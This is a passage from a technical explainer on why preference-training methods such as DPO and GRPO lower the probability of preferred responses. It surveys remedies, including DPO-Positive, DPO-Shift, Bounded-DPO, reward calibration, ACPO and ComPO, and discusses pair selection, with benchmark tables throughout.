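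If a shared step has the same influence wherever it occurs, a stock opening phrase that appears in all eight responses of the group with two correct and six wrong gets no net push. A useful step that appears in both correct responses and three of the wrong ones still gets a positive push, because 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = 1.73. The same step would get a negative push if it appeared in only one correct response and all six wrong ones. Training therefore discourages a good step when it appears in a larger share of the wrong responses than of the correct ones.

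In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on correct responses alone mainly raised the probability of formatting and template tokens, while with GRPO more of the increase went to nouns, verbs and words that connect steps of reasoning. Tokens that GRPO made more probable were more likely to lead to a correct answer than those it made less probable, whether they came from correct or incorrect responses. Keeping all the responses to a prompt in the same update, and balancing correct and incorrect ones, improved results in mathematics.

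These findings explain why removing the downward push lowered scores in the earlier study. They also mean that that study's definition of lazy likelihood displacement, which includes small gains, counts some harmless cancellation as failure. Using a different measurement, Wang, Wang and colleagues found a compatible result in GRPO and in PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. The downward pushes worked against the upward ones without steering the model towards particular answers, which may keep it exploring alternatives.

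Cancellation is weaker in methods that sample only one response per prompt. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) tests a filter for these methods that penalises a failed attempt only at the tokens where the model was least certain. *Cliff* (2026) instead locates the first mistake in a wrong answer and treats the steps before it more favourably. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) observes the opposite problem in correct answers, which can contain faulty steps that receive full credit.

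### Collapse in models that use search

The most severe damage appears in models that learn to call a search engine. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* tracked Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters learning to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. At first, the reward rose while the probability of correct responses stayed flat. Between about steps 60 and 120 of one run, that probability declined slowly while the reward kept rising. The probability then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward collapsed. All four models collapsed within 300 steps.

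GRPO contributed to this by penalising correct searches when the final answer was wrong. By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response. Search results also make the text after them less predictable for the model, because the model did not write them.

The paper calls the last stage a "death spiral", in which lower probabilities strengthen the pushes from wrong responses, and those pushes lower the probabilities further. The model's predictions became more spread out, the opposite of the squeezing effect, and it eventually wrote random tokens.

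PPO is more stable in this setting, possibly because it can credit a good search even when the answer is wrong. It does this by training a second network to estimate the expected reward partway through a response.

The proposed remedy adds a penalty whenever an update lowers the total probability of an action, such as one search query, in a response with an advantage of zero or more. The penalty applies only to the tokens that became less likely. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, training collapsed around step 200 without the penalty and around step 220 with a penalty weight of 0.01, but stayed stable with a weight of 0.2. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers on seven sets of questions.

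| Model | GRPO | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B Base | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 39.6% | 48.3% |

The GRPO scores come from an earlier study's best checkpoints before collapse, so the gains aren't measured against a collapsed model, though they may partly reflect longer stable training. The penalty also limits how far each update can move the model, which could prevent a collapse caused by something other than displacement, such as small numerical differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. The decline in correct responses well before rewards fell is stronger evidence that displacement plays a part.

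## What changes to the loss and the data achieve

Reinforcement learning costs much more than training on fixed pairs, so most proposed remedies keep the pairs and change the loss or the choice of data. Most changes to the loss alter the ratio d_w/d_l, which compares the push that raises the preferred response with the push that lowers the dispreferred one. DPO keeps this ratio at 1. In the earlier example with gradients of length 1 and 2, the preferred response stops losing probability once the ratio reaches 1.2, and both responses gain once it passes 3.33. (SquaredPO and AuxDPO, covered earlier, change the penalty behind DPO and the rewards it can express.)

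### Holding up the preferred response

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024, in the paper that linked the fall to small edit distances. It adds a penalty that applies only while the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model:

loss = −log σ( β [log t₊ − log t₋ − λ · max(0, −log t₊)] )

As before, t₊ is the factor by which training has changed the preferred response's probability. The ratio d_w/d_l is 1 + λ while t₊ is below 1, and 1 otherwise. Pal and colleagues set λ between 5 and 500, according to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024). Even λ = 5 gives a ratio of 6, which in the example would raise the probabilities of both responses until the preferred one was back at its original probability.

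The penalty raises the loss when the preferred response becomes less likely, but it does not rule out such a fall. If the preferred response loses half its probability at λ = 5, the loss returns to its starting value once the dispreferred response is 64 times less likely. That is a drop of only 4.2 in log probability, and DPO lowered the log probability of dispreferred responses by 26 in one experiment described earlier. *Rethinking DPO* makes the same objection more generally, since the loss still reaches its minimum whenever the dispreferred response has zero probability and the preferred one has more than zero. In a small test with four prompts and four responses to each, DPO-Positive kept the preferred responses from losing probability but, like DPO, failed to suppress some of the responses outside the pairs.

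Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, instead added an SFT term for the preferred response:

loss = DPO loss − (α / L) · log p(y+ | x)

L is the number of tokens in the preferred response. Llama 2 70B Chat wrote 30 solutions to each problem in the training set of GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics, and each training pair combined a correct solution with an incorrect one. The same was done with MATH, a set of competition problems, and ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives test accuracy after one round of training.

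| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| SFT on the preferred solutions | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 10.5% | 83.5% |
| DPO with the added term | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |

Three more rounds, each with new solutions from the latest model, raised the GSM8K score to 81.6%.

Both parts of the loss, SFT and DPO, contributed. SFT alone made the incorrect solutions more likely along with the correct ones, while DPO alone made the correct GSM8K solutions less likely. The combined loss made correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely. Preventing the drop in correct solutions can't be the only reason the SFT term helped, because it also helped on MATH and ARC, where DPO alone made the preferred solutions slightly more likely.

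Later results for the SFT term conflict. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found that the term lowered performance over repeated rounds of training, and concluded that it helps when the starting model has had too little SFT. That does not fit the GSM8K results, where the combined loss reached 73.1% with or without SFT beforehand. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo-7B-SFT's average score on seven general benchmarks fell by 1.6 points with DPO and by 4.9 points with DPO plus an SFT term. With the SFT term, its score on the science questions fell by 12.8 points.

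Some of the disagreement may come from the weight of the added term. At β = 0.1, the DPO push starts with a weight of 0.05. With α = 1 and a preferred response of 200 tokens, the term from Pang and colleagues adds 0.005, which makes the total weight on the preferred response 1.1 times the DPO weight. *Rethinking DPO* doesn't divide the term by length, so the same α adds 1 and the total is 21 times the DPO weight. Both ratios grow during training, because the DPO weight shrinks as the margin increases and the added term's weight stays fixed.

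Pang and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the term is necessary when the training responses come from sources other than the model being trained. Their model wrote nearly all of its own training responses, so both responses in a pair were already fairly likely.

The term does not limit how much less likely the dispreferred response becomes. When Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with a similar loss, the average token in the dispreferred responses became about 1.2 million times less likely.

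### Pushing less against the dispreferred response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the dispreferred response's term by a factor f between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ( β log t₊ − f β log t₋ )

The ratio d_w/d_l becomes 1/f. With f = 0.5 in the two-gradient example, the preferred response gains at a rate of 0.4 instead of losing at 0.2. But the gap between the responses grows at 1.2 instead of 2.6, because the dispreferred response falls much more slowly.

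Yang and colleagues prove this trade-off for a single training step. If we leave out a common weight, the preferred response's rate of change is higher than DPO's by (1 − f)(s_w · s_l), and the gap's rate of change is lower than DPO's by (1 − f)(|s_l|² − s_w · s_l). For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback test pairs, they found that the first difference was positive in 71.4% of pairs and the second in 81.7%, so most pairs, but not all, involve a trade-off.

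Even a factor f close to 1 can have a large effect. If both log probabilities fall by 100, DPO's margin stays the same, but with f = 0.95 the quantity inside the loss drops by 5β, so the loss penalizes a joint fall. The perplexity of preferred test responses was 4.5 after training with f = 0.95 and 19.0 after DPO, so an average token was about four times as likely with f = 0.95.

The answers did not improve correspondingly. On MT-Bench, where another model grades conversations, the same Llama model scored 6.44 with f = 0.95 and 6.51 with DPO. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings of f, some constant and some changing during training. Seven beat DPO on Llama 3 8B and three on Qwen2 7B, but only two did so on both. DPO-Shift did better in direct comparisons with DPO when f was close to 1. In those comparisons, however, the judge saw the data set's preferred response and had to consider which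 answer was closer to it, which favours a model trained to keep such responses likely.

A constant factor still rewards training for suppressing the dispreferred response forever. Bounded-DPO, the method from *Rethinking DPO*, limits that reward by replacing the dispreferred response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

λ p(y− | x) + (1 − λ) p_ref(y− | x)

With λ = 0.5, reducing the dispreferred response's probability to zero can only halve this quantity. Once that response is rare, almost all further progress has to come from making the preferred one more likely. For a single pair, if the loss never rises above its starting value, the preferred response cannot fall below half its reference probability.

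*Rethinking DPO* compares four losses on the same models and data. IFEval measures whether a model follows checkable instructions.

| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Each score comes from one training run, and most of the differences are small. The SFT term lowered the GSM8K score by half a point, or about seven of the 1,319 test problems, which hardly contradicts the 11-point gain that Pang and colleagues measured with a much larger model.

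### Adjusting the push during training

The right ratio depends on the two gradients, which change from pair to pair and from step to step. Reward calibration, from Chen, Wu and colleagues, estimates their lengths during training and aims for

d_w / d_l = |s_l| / |s_w|

This value is the middle of the disentanglement band on a logarithmic scale. It equals 2 in the two-gradient example, so calibration multiplies DPO's weight on the preferred response by 1.41 and its weight on the dispreferred response by 0.71.

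The method works with any loss that has these two weights. To save time, it computes gradients only for the model's output layer or last adapter, and smooths the estimates over many steps. Training Mistral 7B with adapters took about 11.4 hours instead of 11. Training all of Pythia-410M's parameters took 59 minutes instead of 50.

Calibration helped most where ordinary training had gone badly. It raised Mistral 7B's DPO average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. But SimPO and DIL-BCE reached 36.4 without calibration, and adding it changed their scores by less than 0.1. With Qwen2.5 7B, calibration raised the DPO average by only 0.5 points.

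Mistral's low DPO average is also odd. It scored 22.7% on ARC and 11.7% on MMLU-Pro, close to guessing, yet its 37.6% on GSM8K was as good as the other models' scores. A general collapse should have lowered its GSM8K score too, so the 12-point gain may partly reflect how multiple-choice tests score answers. There is also some evidence from generated text. For the smaller Pythia-2.8B, a judge preferred answers after calibrated DPO to those after ordinary DPO 70.6% of the time.

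Mouiche and Bahi adjust the push in response to the squeezing effect. Their gate g takes the place of f in the DPO-Shift loss, and its value depends on how likely the dispreferred response currently is:

g = σ( 50 (s − 0.10) )

Here s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 at s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.02 at s = 0.02, so the push nearly disappears once the response is very unlikely. The gate also keeps the quantity inside the loss smaller, so the push on the preferred response lasts longer.

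The table compares several losses on Pythia-410M with the HH data. It gives average changes in log probability relative to the model after SFT, including changes for unrelated responses.

| Training | Preferred | Dispreferred | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
| DPO after SFT on both responses | −12.2 | −21.1 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.4 | −25.1 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −9.4 | −7.8 |
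| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −6.7 | −3.0 |
| DPO with the gate | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |

The gate reversed the fall, but so did Cal-DPO, which pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets. IPO's finite target removed most of the fall. Much of the benefit may therefore come from stopping the margin from growing without limit, whichever method does this. The drawback is a smaller margin, which grew by 8.5 with the gate and by 14.5 without it.

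DPO-Shift had little effect here, although it had a large effect on Llama 3 8B in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The cause of the difference is unclear because the two experiments used different models and data, and Mouiche and Bahi trained for five or six passes over the data while Yang and colleagues trained for one.

### A test on models that read images

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea in *ACPO* to models that answer questions about images. Correct and incorrect descriptions of an image often share many words, which can cause the interference described earlier. The researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to phrases that are common in text but do not match the picture.

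ACPO weakens the push once a pair reaches a target that grows with length. With r₊ and r₋ as the two implicit rewards and L₊ and L₋ as the response lengths, the loss is

loss = −log σ( r₊ − a · r₋ ), where a = [r₊ − 0.1 (L₊ + L₋)] / r₋

Training treats a as a constant when computing the gradient, and the experiments kept it between 0.3 and 0.95. For two responses of 50 tokens each, the target is 10. If the preferred response has a reward of 2 and the dispreferred one has a reward of −25, a is 0.32, so the push against the dispreferred response is about a third of its usual strength. If the rewards are 2 and −5, the pair has not reached the target, so a stays at its upper limit of 0.95.

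When InternVL3 models were trained on about 320,000 pairs, the implicit reward of the preferred responses ended near 10 with ACPO and near 2 with DPO, and the margins were about 30 and 27. ACPO therefore raised the reward of the preferred responses above DPO's without reducing the margin. The trade-off proved in DPO-Shift does not rule this out, because the proof covers one step and ACPO applies nearly the full push until a pair reaches its target.

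A final reward of 2 also means that the preferred responses were more likely after DPO than before it. Their likelihood rose further during training and then partly fell back, so this is not likelihood displacement in the sense of ending lower than it started.

The next table shows scores on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that are not in an image. Every method used the same pairs.

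| Training | InternVL3 14B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| DPO | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| IPO | 88.7 | 85.6 |
| SimPO | 87.8 | 83.3 |
| DPO-Shift | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| ACPO | 89.2 | 89.3 |

Only ACPO improved on the starting model at both sizes, but by less than one point, so on this test it mainly avoided damage that the other methods caused. The gain was larger on MM-IFEval, which tests instruction following with images. There the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.48 before training, 0.50 with DPO and 0.57 with ACPO. The preference data are proprietary, so other groups cannot repeat the experiment exactly.

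### Learning from close pairs without a fixed loss

ComPO is the method that Chen, Chen and colleagues used on close pairs in the win-rate comparison described earlier. They presented it in 2025 and extended it in 2026. Instead of following the gradient of a loss, it tries many small random changes z to the model's output layer. The simplest form of the update is

sum over trials of v · z

where v is +1 if the change makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, and −1 otherwise. The practical version then discards the small entries in this sum.

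This check is stricter than a margin. DPO's step in the two-gradient example would fail it because that step makes both responses less likely. For a single pair and small changes, the two pushes have a ratio of |s_l| / |s_w| in the expected direction of the sum. Reward calibration, a very different method, aims for the same ratio.

This requires ComPO to evaluate each pair repeatedly. About 15% of random changes pass the check when the cosine between the gradients is 0.6, but only about 5% do when it is 0.95, so the pairs with the most interference need the most trials.

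Besides the higher win rates, Chen, Chen and colleagues report changes in individual pairs' probabilities that are consistent with less displacement. Their proof that the method converges assumes that passing the check agrees with an underlying measure of quality that nobody can observe directly.

The 2026 version addresses the rest of the model's output. It has the model generate new text, uses that text to estimate the KL divergence from the reference model, and adjusts the size of the updates accordingly. As in HyPO, the new text needs no labels, and only the original pairs indicate which response is better.

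### Choosing pairs that differ in the right way

Developers can also leave the loss alone and choose different pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives a formula for what perfect training learns from two sources of responses:

p(y | x) ∝ p_ref(y | x) · [p_w(y | x) / p_l(y | x)]^(1/β)

Here p_w and p_l are the probabilities that the preferred and dispreferred sources produce a response. A response gains if it is more common among the preferred responses than among the dispreferred ones, regardless of its quality.

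Suppose refusals make up 95% of the preferred responses and 50% of the dispreferred ones, and the two sources are otherwise alike. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a refusal by 19. If refusals make up 90% of both, the odds don't change. The model also learns any other difference between the sources, so if the preferred responses tend to be longer, its own responses become longer too.

The formula assumes perfect training on unlimited data. In the refusal experiment, most pairs contained two refusals, and the models became less likely to refuse rather than learning nothing from these pairs. Choosing pairs with contrasting responses may therefore both provide a clearer training signal and reduce interference between the responses.

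*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that high contrast between the two responses in each pair was critical for improvement during DPO. When strong models wrote the responses and another model judged them, both responses tended to be good and differed too little. Pairs built to differ in quality did significantly better than the OLMo 2 preference data. Adding pairs in which a large model's response was preferred to a small model's improved results further, because the two kinds of data improved different skills.

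Filtering by CHES score selects pairs whose responses differ in the model's embeddings, which is not the same as differing in quality. Two solutions to a mathematics problem can be almost identical except for one wrong step, so a judge would see a large gap in quality while CHES might flag the pair as risky. Discarding the pair would remove the interference but also a precise lesson about the mistake, which is a reason to use gentler losses or ComPO on such pairs instead. But when both responses are acceptable refusals, dropping the pair loses little.

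### Recovered probability and better answers

Most of these studies show that the preferred response kept or regained its probability. Fewer measure whether worse responses became rarer, and the refusal experiment showed that one can happen without the other.

Mouiche and Bahi tracked the probability of unrelated responses, which is a step towards measuring the rest of the distribution. A fall in that probability is hard to interpret because a model should rarely answer a different question from the one in the prompt. The harm would come from a fall in the probability of other good answers to the same prompt. *Rethinking DPO* tracked the combined probability of the two responses in each pair, which declined under DPO and held steady under Bounded-DPO. But for long texts, the two responses together account for almost none of the model's output, so their combined probability indicates little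 about the quality of everything else.

POPE and refusal rates show more directly whether undesired responses become more likely, because they test the model's own answers. Accuracy in mathematics does too, since more correct answers mean fewer wrong ones. On these measures, the added likelihood term has the largest single result on reasoning, in one 70-billion-parameter model, and ACPO has the most direct result on details that models invent about images.

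Another approach acts on a response outside the pair. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) keeps the usual loss and adds a penalty on a third, generated response:

loss = pair loss + λ · w · penalty(y_g)

Here y_g is the generated response, and w controls when the penalty applies. The penalty covers text that ordinary DPO ignores, but the generated response has no label, so the penalty could also suppress a good answer. (The paper's name for this method, DPOP, refers to DPO-Positive in other papers.)

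### What developers use

Some developers say they adopted these remedies because of falling likelihoods. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, trained a Polish-language model with 11 billion parameters. They chose DPO-Positive after trying DPO, PPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, explaining that DPO tends to lower the preferred response's probability when the two responses are very similar.

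The developers used β = 0.05 and λ = 2.5. In their version of the formula, β does not multiply the penalty, so this λ corresponds to 50 in the version above, well within the range that Pal and colleagues used. To select pairs for contrast, they also scored every response from 0 to 10 with reward models and dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than two points. Their report does not separate the effect of the loss from that of the filter.

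The added likelihood term has also been used to train released models. *Rethinking DPO* lists Nvidia's 2024 report on Nemotron-4 340B among the works that noticed the problem and proposed this term. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a version of Llama 3.1 8B that evaluates other models' answers, was trained with the term at α = 1 after its developers also tried 0.5. They applied it only to the preferred responses to avoid making poor ones more likely.

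The OLMo developers use a length-normalised loss, which divides each response's log ratio by its number of tokens. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used this loss on OLMo 2 7B with β = 5, which for a 200-token response is equivalent to β = 0.025 in ordinary DPO. As in SimPO, the ratio d_w/d_l becomes the length of the dispreferred response divided by that of the preferred one. If gradients grow in proportion to length, this is also the ratio that reward calibration is designed to produce, and the length-normalised loss achieves it without extra computation.

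Olmo 3's developers also controlled response length in the preference data, because the preferred responses were often longer. This made the model's answers much shorter and lowered its benchmark performance somewhat, but they found that shorter answers could help the reinforcement learning that followed.

Scores can also drop after DPO for reasons unrelated to the loss or the pairs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks. The model's developers trained it on one of the Olmo 3 preference data sets. DPO converged, but the model did worse on benchmarks than it had after SFT. The same recipe did not lower the scores of a model without a router. The developers suspected the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the subnetworks. They had set up these mechanisms for the much higher learning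 rates of earlier stages. When they switched them off, DPO improved the model's answers and preserved its reasoning.
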